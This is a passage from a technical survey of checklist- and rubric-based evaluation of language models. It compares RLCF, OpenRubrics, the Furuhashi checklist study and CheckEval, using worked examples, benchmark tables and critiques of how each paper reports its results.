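The two evaluations disagree on coverage, although Viswanathan and colleagues write that their trends are consistent. The researchers rated candidate-based lists as more comprehensive, while GPT-4o rated them as less so. Better coverage was a main reason for showing the model some responses, so this disagreement leaves the central claim unsettled. The overall preference for candidate-based lists is more convincing in GPT-4o's ratings, because the researchers preferred them for only 28 of 50 instructions, against 19 for the alternative.

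The researchers and GPT-4o also differed widely in their ratings of whether items were atomic. The researchers found many compound items in the direct lists, whereas GPT-4o found almost none. Compound items are a problem because judges tend to be lenient with them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues of cases where a judge wrongly passed an item. In 36% of those cases, the item had several parts and the response met only some.

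RLCF adds the same compound item to every list. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To stop this, Viswanathan and colleagues added a "universal requirement" that the response address the request without off-topic material and suit the context in tone. Each RLCF list therefore combines instance-specific items with one corpus-wide item, which has the maximum weight of 100.

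### What the weights do

This invented example shows how weights can change a ranking. A user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and why it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Response A answers both parts correctly in plain text. Response B has a heading and a friendly closing line, but says that water boils sooner on a mountain because the air is colder, when the real reason is lower air pressure.

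| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response say that water boils at 100 °C at sea level? | 100 | yes | yes |
| Does it explain the difference by lower air pressure? | 90 | yes | no |
| Does it have a heading? | 20 | no | yes |
| Does it end on a friendly note? | 10 | no | yes |
| **Pass rate** | | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| **Weighted pass rate** | | 190/220 = 0.86 | 130/220 = 0.59 |

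Response A wins as long as the explanation has more weight than the heading and the closing line together, so the explanation's weight could fall from 90 to 31 without changing the result.

The weights that models assign in practice can be much closer together. For a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects command in the fire service, RLCF's list has five items: explaining the effect (weight 100), logical flow (90), covering several effects (80), avoiding irrelevant information (75), and being concise (75). A response that doesn't explain the effect loses 100 of 420 points, or 24%. A correct but rambling response can fail the last two items and lose 36%, and the universal item also penalizes off-topic material. Weighting doesn't correct for redundancy if overlapping items all get high weights.

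Viswanathan and colleagues don't compare their weights with equal ones, and later evidence on weighting is mixed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and the judge's answers the same, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement from weighting. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, doubt that a model can assign sensible weights to a whole list at once. They have the model compare every pair of items in both orders and decide which is more important, then calculate the weights that best fit these decisions. They report that this method picks the preferred response more accurately than equal weights on six benchmarks, and that it also beats weights a model assigns directly. A list of ten items needs at least 90 comparisons, but the weights can be reused for every response to that instruction.

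### From item scores to a trained model

RLCF's items are yes/no questions, but its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the response on each one from 0 to 100. The researchers sample 25 such scores and take the mean, which gives a graded answer without access to the model's probabilities.

Language models are bad at checks such as counting letters, so the writing model also produces a small program whenever code can verify an item exactly. The program's result, 0 or 100, is averaged with the judge's score, which protects against programs that check too little. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the program passed both a good translation and a garbled one with fragments of other languages, but the judge gave the garbled one 0. Averaging also reduces the effect of correct programs. If a program finds that a required word is missing but the judge overlooks this and gives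 90, the item still scores 45.

To create training data, Viswanathan and colleagues wrote candidate-based lists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train, produced two responses to each instruction. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and labelled the response with the higher weighted score "chosen" and the other "rejected". They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

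They tested the trained model on five benchmarks. IFEval has requirements that a program can check, and InFoBench reports the share of items passed. The FollowBench figure is the share of responses that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report how often a judge prefers the model's response to one from a GPT-4 model.

| Source of the training scores | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
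|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| RLCF, direct lists | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
| RLCF, candidate-based lists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(The IFEval column is the mean of the four scores in the paper. The paper's own averages for Skywork, 76.0, and for direct lists, 76.9, don't match those scores.)

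The most informative comparison is the second row, where the same large model, also sampled 25 times but without a checklist, made the trained model slightly worse on every benchmark. With candidate-based checklists, the trained model improved on all five. In their own later run of InFoBench, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025, *OpenRubrics*) found a similar gain, from 76.0 before RLCF to 81.5 after it. However, the Skywork reward model was far better on AlpacaEval, so the RLCF paper's title is too broad if it refers to every kind of task.

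Candidate-based lists led to scores about 2.5 points higher than direct ones on FollowBench and 2.8 points higher on IFEval, but made no difference on InFoBench. Viswanathan and colleagues mention that IFEval results varied somewhat between the models they trained, so the IFEval gap may be partly noise.

There is also no sign that candidate-based lists are better at picking the preferred response. In Zhou and Tan's RewardBench test, with GPT-5 as the judge, their version of the candidate-based method got 70 of the 100 pairs right and TICK got 75. The difference is too small to show that either method is better.

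The grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, using 25 samples per item. With 5 samples per item it took 40 hours, and the trained model did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench.

### OpenRubrics: items from a preferred and a rejected answer

RLCF's writing model sees responses of varying quality, but nobody has told it which ones people prefer. Liu and colleagues add this information. Their writing model, GPT-4.1-mini, receives an instruction with a chosen and a rejected response, or a longer list in order of preference, and works in three steps:

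1. It turns every explicit requirement in the instruction into a "hard rule".
2. It notes the specific ways in which the better response is better.
3. It rewrites each of these observations as a general "principle" that mentions no names, numbers or facts from the responses.

A model then judges the pair using the new list. If it doesn't pick the response labelled as better, Liu and colleagues discard the list.

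For a request to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, their system wrote three hard rules, including the length limit, and five principles, such as using sensory language and avoiding unnecessary elaboration. Two judges without the list chose a longer response that broke the limit. The judge with the list chose the response that met the limit.

The third step does the opposite of RocketEval. In the Everest example, RocketEval would put the climbers' names in the item. OpenRubrics would reduce the difference between a correct and an incorrect response to a general item like "The response is factually accurate", which again requires the judge to know the answer.

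Liu and colleagues used the lists that survived filtering to train one Qwen3-8B model to write lists and another to judge responses with them. After training, the writer sees only the instruction, so it no longer contrasts responses. The judge reads both responses and picks one, without calculating a pass rate. Average accuracy on the paper's benchmarks rose from 57.7% for the untrained model to 70.1%. The researchers credit contrast and filtering, but they also trained the judge and report no version trained on lists written without contrast, so the 12-point gain can only be attributed to the whole system.

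The lists also tend to be short. *Rubricon* (2026) compares them with lists by human experts on four datasets. OpenRubrics lists averaged 7.9 items for health questions, where the experts' lists averaged 14.7, and 11.8 for professional tasks in ProfBench, where the experts' averaged 30.5. They were longer than the experts' lists on only one dataset. Gaps this large make it less likely that a list covers what matters, though a short list still can.

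### Faults that every response shares

Comparing the available responses produces items that separate them, so it can't reveal a fault that they all share. For example, Zhang and colleagues' annotators required rest breaks in the walking tour for elderly people. If every candidate response leaves out the breaks, a comparison might produce four items on things like distances and opening hours, but none on rest.

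This does no harm when the aim is to rank those same candidates, since all of them would fail the missing item. But the best candidate can get a pass rate of 1.0 when it should get 0.8. A later model whose response includes rest breaks will also score 1.0, so the scores won't show the improvement.

This problem affects the methods to different degrees. OpenRubrics takes hard rules straight from the instruction, so a word limit stays on the list even if both responses break it. Only its principles depend on differences between the responses. RLCF asks the writing model for all possible ways to fail, which can include some that no candidate shows. However, its candidates and the model it trains all come from the Qwen2.5 family, so the candidates may well share the faults that training most needs to correct. Even an item that covers such a fault has little effect if both responses in a training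 pair fail it, because it gives no reason to prefer either one. Fitted weights have a similar limit, since a predictor can't learn the importance of an item that the scored responses all pass or all fail.

Some later methods deliberately make the problem worse. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) prompts the model to leave out any item that applies equally to all responses. Others try to reduce the problem. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) also turns content that both responses share into items, which preserves shared strengths but still misses shared omissions. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a plausible but worse version of a good response. Comparing the two can reveal the faults that the model added, but not those that the good response already has. The missing information about rest breaks has to come from elsewhere, such as a better reference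 answer or a person who knows the task.

Contrast can also add items that don't belong. *C2* (2026) trained its list writer on contrasts, and its error analysis found that the writer occasionally invented requirements beyond the instruction to sharpen the difference between two responses. If people happened to prefer the longer response in a pair, the item "gives more detail" would predict their choice, so OpenRubrics' filter would keep it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may reproduce biases in the preference data.

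Comparing more responses may help with this second problem. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested lists on pairs where the worse response was longer or had more formatting. Accuracy generally fell, but less so when the method had compared additional responses while writing the list.

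## Do per-instruction checklists improve a judge? The 2025 test by Furuhashi and colleagues

All the methods so far rest on the assumption that a judge does better with a checklist than without one, which Furuhashi and colleagues tested. GPT-4o wrote 22,985 checklist items under six policies, and eight judges graded the same responses with and without the resulting checklists. The checklists usually helped when a judge chose between two responses, but they didn't reliably bring 1-to-5 scores closer to human ones.

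### Six kinds of list and eight judges

The baseline prompt asked for precise yes/no items covering everything directly relevant to the instruction. A "specify" version also told GPT-4o to consider possible answers. Another version asked for half as many items as the baseline list, and a fourth asked for 1.5 times as many. For the self-refined lists, GPT-4o rated each baseline item from 1 to 5, wrote feedback and then revised the list. The sixth policy used TICK's prompt without its examples.

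The pairs came from LLMBar, a set of 885 pairs in which people marked the response that follows the instruction better. Some are adversarial, meaning their creators wrote them to mislead LLM judges. Human annotators agreed on more than 90% of the labels. The single responses were the 250 InFoBench answers that three experts had rated from 1 to 5. Furuhashi and colleagues used the experts' average, rounded to a whole number, as each answer's correct score.

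The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families. With a checklist, a judge answered each item "yes", "no" or "n/a" and then gave an overall verdict, as in WildBench, so the study doesn't test verdicts calculated from pass rates. Without a checklist, the judge had to explain its reasons before giving a verdict. The comparison therefore reflects the combined effect of adding the checklist and removing the explanation.

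### Using a list only when the verdicts vary

Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when it is unsure. To find those cases, they had each judge grade every pair of responses ten times without a checklist, five times in each order, and counted the votes for the less popular response. If that count reached a threshold k, the judge graded the pair again with the checklist.

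Suppose seven verdicts favour response 1 and three favour response 2, so the count is 3. If k is 3, the judge uses the checklist and the new majority decides, but if k is 4, the original verdict stands. The researchers tried every k from 1 to 5. When the judge scored single responses, they used the standard deviation of its ten scores instead, with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. For example, the scores 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.63.

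The rule also detects position bias, because a judge that always picks the first response will give each response five of the ten votes. LLMBar has no ties, so the study scores a five-to-five split as half a correct answer. When k is 5, the lists replace only these splits, so they only need to get more than half of the pairs right to raise accuracy. The rule can't detect a judge that is wrong all ten times, and it doesn't save any judging calls, because the judge must first give ten verdicts without a list.

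### Gains for pairs, none for single scores

Selective use of checklists brought a statistically significant gain on LLMBar in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and kind of checklist. All 20 gains came from four of the eight judges. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with all six kinds, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The 20 results aren't independent, because all six tests for a judge start from the same ten verdicts. Furuhashi and colleagues don't specify which threshold they tested, or whether they compared selective use with no checklists or with checklists for every pair. If they picked the best threshold after seeing the results, the gains would look larger than they are.

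On InFoBench, using checklists selectively brought no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations. Gemma-2-27B and Ministral-8B agreed more with the human scores the more often they used a checklist, which is evidence against withholding checklists. Checklists made little difference for most of the other judges.

The table shows how many of the eight judges did best or worst with each option. Qwen2.5-32B did best on LLMBar with both half-length and longer lists, so the column for best results on LLMBar adds up to nine.

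| Option | Average items (LLMBar) | LLMBar: best | LLMBar: worst | InFoBench: best | InFoBench: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Specify | 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Half length | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 times the length | 7.0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-refined | 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| TICK's prompt | 4.9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Having no list was the worst option for six judges on LLMBar. Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that any checklist helps with pairs, but their own results include two exceptions. GPT-4o did worse with self-refined lists than with none, and so did Qwen2.5-7B with half-length lists. They also describe the gains for small judges as slight. On InFoBench, every judge had at least one kind of list that was worse than no list. (For Gemma-2-27B, the paper names the longer lists as both best and worst, which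 may reflect different thresholds or a mistake.)

### Length, specificity and self-refinement

Changing the checklist length had no consistent effect, but a longer list can still help, depending on the content of the extra items. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash eight human-written items instead of two, its accuracy on their pairs rose by 10 points to 85.3%.

More specific checklists were best for GPT-4o on both datasets, but worst for Gemma-2-9B on InFoBench. Specific items can contain the expected answer, which helps on a calculus problem but is of little use for an open question with many acceptable answers, such as how to be more productive at home. Furuhashi and colleagues classified most of the instructions as open questions, including 43 of the 50 from InFoBench and 75 of the 85 sampled from LLMBar.

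Self-refined lists were best in five of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset, more than any other kind. Later studies give less reason to expect a benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that further rounds of refinement lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by one point and left Gemini 3 Flash's almost unchanged. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 revise hand-written lists for their security reports. It added requirements that the task didn't include, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Self-review deleted 186 items across their experiments. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other item caught, and only two had contributed to failing a correct output.

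The difference in scoring explains part of this contrast. In that test, a report failed if it missed a single item, whereas the judges in the 2025 study gave an overall verdict and could ignore an unnecessary item.

### Which items helped and which did harm

Furuhashi and colleagues then looked for the items responsible, using only their smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They first measured whether a whole list brought the judge's average score closer to the human one:

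effect of the list = |human − no list| − |human − full list|

For lists with a large effect in either direction, they removed one item at a time and measured the change:

effect of removal = |human − full list| − |human − shortened list|

In an invented example, the experts gave a response a 5. The judge's average is 4.8 without a checklist, which is 0.2 from the experts' score, and 3.2 with one, which is 1.8 away. The checklist's effect is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6. This is below the study's cutoff of −1.5 for InFoBench, so the checklist counts as harmful. If removing one item raises the average to 3.5, the effect of removal is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and that item counts as harmful too.

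On LLMBar, 42% of the items in harmful lists counted as harmful, and 53% of those in helpful lists counted as helpful. On InFoBench, the figures were 41% and 100% (56 of 56).

Many of these labels could be noise. Most effects on LLMBar were between −0.1 and 0.1, and with ten verdicts per pair, a single changed verdict moves the average by 0.1. Selecting the lists also adds a bias, because a list that did unusually well partly by luck will tend to do worse on any rerun, whichever item is missing. This may be why all 56 items in the helpful InFoBench lists seemed to matter.

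One of the study's examples shows that the labels are unstable. For a request to make an email more professional, the baseline list and the list from TICK's prompt both included an item on whether the email kept a professional tone throughout. The item was labelled helpful in the first list and harmful in the second. The same happened with an item about the subject line. Whether an item helps therefore depends not only on its wording but also on things like the other items in the list, the response and chance.

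### Most harmful items were sensible

The researchers also read 293 items by hand, mostly those with the largest effects. Of these, 204 were harmful, 102 from each dataset, though the main text gives only the per-dataset number.

Of the 89 helpful items, 57% covered something the instruction explicitly asked for and 28% covered something important it left unstated. The rest were about things like extra content, clarity or tone. The harmful items were similar. The researchers judged 87% of them reasonable for their instruction and most of the others too narrow.

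On InFoBench, 102 items were harmful, meaning that they moved the judge away from the human scores. Of these, 75 (74%) had a human-written counterpart, compared with 29 of the 56 helpful items (52%). The helpful items come from only a few lists, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that people would have left out the harmful items.

### Inconsistent scores or unimportant items

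Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human scores are inconsistent. They argue that when a score doesn't reflect a valid checklist item, the raters may have used vague or shifting criteria.

InFoBench gives this explanation some support. The researchers cite a correlation between the experts of only 0.353 on the easy instructions and 0.519 on the hard ones. Qin and colleagues themselves noted that the easy set contains subjective requirements, such as that a questionnaire should be "helpful". Averaging three experts reduces the noise. If r is the typical correlation between two experts, the reliability of the average is

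3r / (1 + 2r)

which gives 0.62 for the easy instructions and 0.76 for the hard ones. A perfect judge's scores could then correlate with the average at no more than the square root of these figures, about 0.79 and 0.87. Noise of this size could hide a small benefit from checklists, but probably not a large one.

But inconsistent labels can't account for most of the reasonable but harmful items in LLMBar. Its annotators agreed more than 90% of the time, yet 85 of its 102 harmful items were reasonable.

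A valid item may have little influence on an overall judgment. On InFoBench's scale, a response can omit minor details and still get a 4 out of 5, so an expert may notice a failed item and hardly lower the score. A valid item can also fail to distinguish between two responses. Zhang and colleagues describe two answers about hydration that both met every human-written item, so the judge had to choose on other grounds.

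Model-written lists make this more likely because they often include minor points as strict requirements. Zhang and colleagues rated how rigid each item was and how necessary it was for the instruction. The two ratings correlated at 0.31 for human-written items and 0.13 for model-written ones.

In one InFoBench task, the user asked which programming language a short piece of code was in. The experts gave the response a 5, and so did Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist. The checklist tested whether the response recognized the "printf" function and the form of the condition as typical of C, and the judge gave a lower score when using it. A response that said only "C" would answer the question but fail both items. These clues are useful for identifying the language, but the user hadn't asked for an explanation.

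Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect with human labels and a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used ten general items to check whether answers were faithful to their sources. When answers had to pass every item, only 41% of those that people had marked as faithful passed. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed one item, which ruled out conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. When the judge read the same ten criteria as a paragraph and gave one verdict, 75% of the faithful answers passed. The judge no longer treated every small inference as a reason to fail an answer.

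A third possibility is that the items were fine but Qwen2.5-7B answered them wrongly. The study doesn't compare the model's answers with human ones. Such a comparison is already possible for InFoBench's human-written items, because the experts who scored the 250 responses also answered those items. Their answers could show how often the judge made mistakes and how much each item affected the experts' scores.

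The importance of an item also depends on what the human label measures. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that split an answer into separate claims with judges that assessed it as a whole. When the label depended on completeness, checking the answer's own claims worked worse than one overall verdict, since those checks did not address what was missing. Checking whether the answer covered each claim in a reference text did address this, and on one dataset it was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the overall verdict.

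### Tests with newer judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study with 2026 models, but *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 *decision models* on 419 LLMBar pairs. These are judges that return a probability for each possible answer to a question without writing any text. In one condition, the model chose directly between the two responses. In the other, it graded each response separately on six general items and three to six instruction-specific items written by Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of these judges.

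| Judge | Direct choice | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Clef | 64.0 | 81.1 |
| Clef-flash | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| Kev-4B | 71.8 | 81.1 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 87.4 | 85.2 |
| d1-ultra | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| DReX-Max | 88.3 | 87.8 |

The checklist significantly helped the four weaker judges but made no significant difference to the three stronger ones. Subramanian concludes that checklists make up for small models' weakness at comparing responses and don't give strong models any new information. The specific items contributed little to the gain on LLMBar, where Kev-4B reached 80.9% with the six general items alone and 81.1% with the full checklist. The specific items mattered more on RewardBench 2, where the judge had to pick the best of four responses. Kev-4B got 70.3% right with them and 60.3% with only the general items.

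For single scores, Subramanian's result resembles the 2025 result from Furuhashi and colleagues. Kev-4B's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings of helpfulness when it gave one score and 0.29 when it used a checklist.

A checklist can also make a judge much less accurate when its items alone decide the verdict. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge 350 pairs from JudgeBench. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a list and 42.9% with lists it had written from the prompt alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when it could see sample responses while writing the lists. The researchers then had GPT-4o split every item that more than two of eight sample responses satisfied. They removed overlapping items and those that favoured a weaker model's responses, and gave less weight to items that tended to agree with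 each other. The lists grew from about 7 items to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3%. Unlike the longer lists in the 2025 study, these had been filtered.

For stronger judges, the extra model calls needed to ask many small questions can be hard to justify. *SESSE* (2026) derives its questions from a judge's past errors and needs about 282 calls per example in one configuration. With capable judges, its accuracy on RewardBench didn't differ significantly from that of a single reasoned verdict.

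Treating uncertain cases differently has held up better, but the extra help doesn't have to be a checklist. Subramanian had a decision model judge every LLMBar pair and sent the least certain ones to Claude Opus 5.5. With pplx-decider 1.2, one of the stronger decision models, sending 17% of the pairs to Opus gave 91.7% accuracy, the same as using Opus for all of them. With the weaker Kev-4B, 80% of the pairs had to go to Opus to come within a percentage point of that accuracy, because its confidence predicted its mistakes poorly. Using checklists only for uncertain cases also relies on the judge's confidence, which may be least reliable in the small judges that most need checklists.

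## One checklist per quality dimension: CheckEval

CheckEval uses one corpus-wide checklist for each quality dimension, so nobody has to write new items for each instruction. Lee and colleagues designed it mainly to make different judges reach the same verdict on the same text. Their judges agreed more when using checklists than when giving ratings, although the size of the gain depends heavily on how agreement is measured. For most judges, checklist scores were also slightly closer to human scores.

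### From seed questions to a full checklist

In the first step, people take the dimensions from a benchmark or define their own, divide each into sub-dimensions, and write one or more *seed questions* for each sub-dimension. For the fluency of summaries, the sub-dimensions are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. The seed question for readability is whether the summary is easy to read and free of unnecessary complexity.

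Lee and colleagues kept people in charge of this step because language models working alone often strayed from the benchmark's definitions, which the human scores follow, at least in principle. If fluency is defined as the quality of single sentences and a model adds items about the order of ideas, the checklist measures something the human raters weren't asked about. The researchers also avoided very narrow seed questions because GPT-4o's variations on them tended to lose the original intent.

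GPT-4o then expands the seed questions in two ways. *Diversification* adds questions that approach the sub-dimension from other angles, and *elaboration* breaks a question into more specific ones. The paper's example starts from a seed question about whether all words are spelled correctly. Elaboration produces a question about the spelling of proper nouns, and diversification produces "Are all sentences complete, with no fragments or missing components?" The second question has little to do with spelling and is identical to the seed question for completeness, which shows that expansion can produce duplicates. GPT-4o applies both methods directly to the seed questions, so every new question is only one step removed from a human-written one.

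Finally, GPT-4o filters the combined list. It removes items for which "yes" wouldn't mean better quality, items that belong to another dimension, and items that repeat one another. It is also prompted to drop exaggerated wording and trivial details. The table lists how many items each step added or removed for the news summaries in SummEval.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
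| Seed questions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Added by diversification | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Added by elaboration | 13 | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| Removed by the filter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Final checklist** | 23 | 29 | 35 | 26 |

The four checklists have 113 items in total, and people wrote at most 15 of them. The filter removed only 9 of 122 candidates for these checklists and 1 of 106 for the second dataset, Topical-Chat.

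To grade a summary, the judge receives the article, the summary, the definition of one dimension and a group of questions. It answers the questions together, and the score for the dimension is the unweighted share of questions the summary passes. In a pilot test, asking one question at a time made no noticeable difference. Small judge models may be an exception, since Wei and colleagues found in RocketEval that earlier answers influenced later ones. Grading all 1,600 summaries with GPT-4o cost about $22, or 1.4 cents per summary.

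### The baselines: G-Eval and SEEval

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with two methods that use ratings. In the method from *G-Eval* (2023), a language model reads a description of the task and the criterion, and writes its own evaluation steps. It then follows these steps and fills in a form with a score. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each:

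score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

If the model gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 3 a probability of 0.4, the score is 3.6.

The version Lee and colleagues ran seems to lack this last step. They drew one random answer from each judge and limited it to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so the score is a whole number and the judge has little room to give reasons. Chiang and Lee had already found, in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, that forcing a judge to output only a number is suboptimal and that G-Eval's generated steps don't always help. A checklist could therefore beat this baseline partly because the baseline is weak.

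SEEval, the other baseline, addresses one of these weaknesses by having the judge write an explanation as part of the evaluation. Wu, Hossain and colleagues (2025) report that SEEval often matches human scores better than G-Eval, without needing the probabilities, and runs 20 times faster.

### Correlation with human scores

The 12 judges were nine open models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-4. Besides SummEval, they graded *Topical-Chat*, a set of conversations in which each reply is supposed to use a given fact. People had scored the replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, meaning how well a reply uses the fact.

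One of these conversations is about rock concerts, and the reply includes the words "I think I have heard that before, I think it was really cool". People gave the reply full marks for naturalness. It passed seven of the eight checklist items that Lee and colleagues print for this example and failed the one on whether each sentence relates directly to the topic. G-Eval's rating of 2 did not show what was wrong.

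Lee and colleagues report that CheckEval's correlation is on average 0.10 higher than G-Eval's, though this figure does not appear in the published abstract. The gain depends on the coefficient. Averaged over the 12 judges, Spearman's ρ rose from 0.40 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval on SummEval, and from 0.48 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat. Pearson's r on Topical-Chat rose from 0.43 to 0.56. These averages come from the paper's detailed results because its summary table swaps the two coefficients for Topical-Chat. SEEval did about as well as G-Eval, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.41 on SummEval and 0.48 on Topical-Chat. The Topical-Chat average is uncertain because the paper prints the same ten figures for SEEval with Mistral-Small and with Llama 3.1 8B, probably by mistake.

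Three judges, Mistral-Small, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, account for 63% of CheckEval's gain over G-Eval on SummEval. All three did badly with G-Eval, and their correlations rose by 0.18 to 0.26 with CheckEval. The other nine judges gained 0.04 on average. With G-Eval, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.32, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.45, so the rating prompt may have worked badly with GPT-4o.

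The results also differ by dimension. This table gives the average Spearman correlation over the 12 judges on SummEval and the number of judges that did better with CheckEval than with G-Eval.

| Dimension | G-Eval | SEEval | CheckEval | Judges better with CheckEval than G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 |
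| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 |

CheckEval clearly helped with coherence and fluency. On consistency, it raised the average but did worse than G-Eval with most judges, including GPT-4 Turbo (0.62 against 0.65). On relevance, nine judges did better with G-Eval.

The relevance items may be part of the problem. SummEval defines relevance as the choice of important content, but two of CheckEval's five seed questions for it are about wording. One is whether the summary uses the same terminology as the source, and the other is whether it incorporates key terms and phrases. A summary that selects the right content and puts it in plainer language could fail both questions and any items GPT-4o derived from them.

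On Topical-Chat, two judges had a lower average Spearman correlation when using CheckEval than when using G-Eval. The average fell from 0.62 to 0.59 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 0.58 to 0.47 for Mistral-Small. CheckEval's weakest dimension was groundedness, where six of the 12 judges, including all three large open models, had lower correlations than with G-Eval. Llama 3.1 70B's groundedness correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

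Lee and colleagues also tested the method on QAGS, a dataset for evaluating whether summaries are factually consistent with news articles. CheckEval had the higher Spearman correlation for nine of the 12 judges. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-72B and both Gemma 2 models. The correlation for Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

CheckEval's best results are close to those of other methods. With Mistral-Large, its strongest judge, it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.55 on SummEval and 0.65 on Topical-Chat. Lee and colleagues list 0.52 and 0.65 for SEEval with Claude 3 Sonnet, and 0.53 and 0.62 for HD-Eval, which breaks criteria into finer ones and fits their weights to human scores. CheckEval is less sensitive to the choice of judge than G-Eval. On SummEval, the standard deviation of its correlations across the 12 judges was about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for G-Eval.

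### How much of the agreement comes from the format

On SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha among the large open judges was 0.67 for CheckEval, 0.05 for G-Eval and 0.06 for SEEval. Among all 12 judges, it was 0.48, 0.09 and 0.08, respectively. The paper's headline gain of 0.45 matches the average difference between CheckEval and G-Eval across both datasets and all the groups of judges it reports. For all 12 judges together, the gain over G-Eval is 0.39 on each dataset.

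With Fleiss' kappa, the advantage is smaller, especially on Topical-Chat, where agreement among the 12 judges rose only from 0.34 to 0.45.

Some of this gain could come from the answer format, since judges have fewer ways to disagree when choosing between "yes" and "no" than among five scores. Lee and colleagues tested this by converting G-Eval's ratings into two categories. On SummEval, they first counted 4 and 5 as "yes", then repeated the calculation with 3 included. The table gives kappa before and after the conversion, using whichever cutoff produced higher agreement. The "best three" are the judges whose scores correlated most closely with human scores under each method.

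| Judges | SummEval: G-Eval | G-Eval, two categories | CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | G-Eval, two categories | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Small | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
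| Best three | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On SummEval, the conversion closes a third of the gap for all 12 judges and more than half of it for the large ones. The rest must have other causes, such as clearer questions. On Topical-Chat, CheckEval has little or no advantage left among the small judges, the GPT models and the best three. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a large gap remains in every group holds only for alpha.

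Kappa is probably the safer measure here. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be almost identical when every judge has answered "yes" or "no" for hundreds of texts, and they are for CheckEval. But G-Eval's converted ratings from the best three judges on SummEval have an alpha of 0.07 and a kappa of 0.47. Missing ratings or a calculation error could explain the difference, and either would cast doubt on G-Eval's very low alphas.

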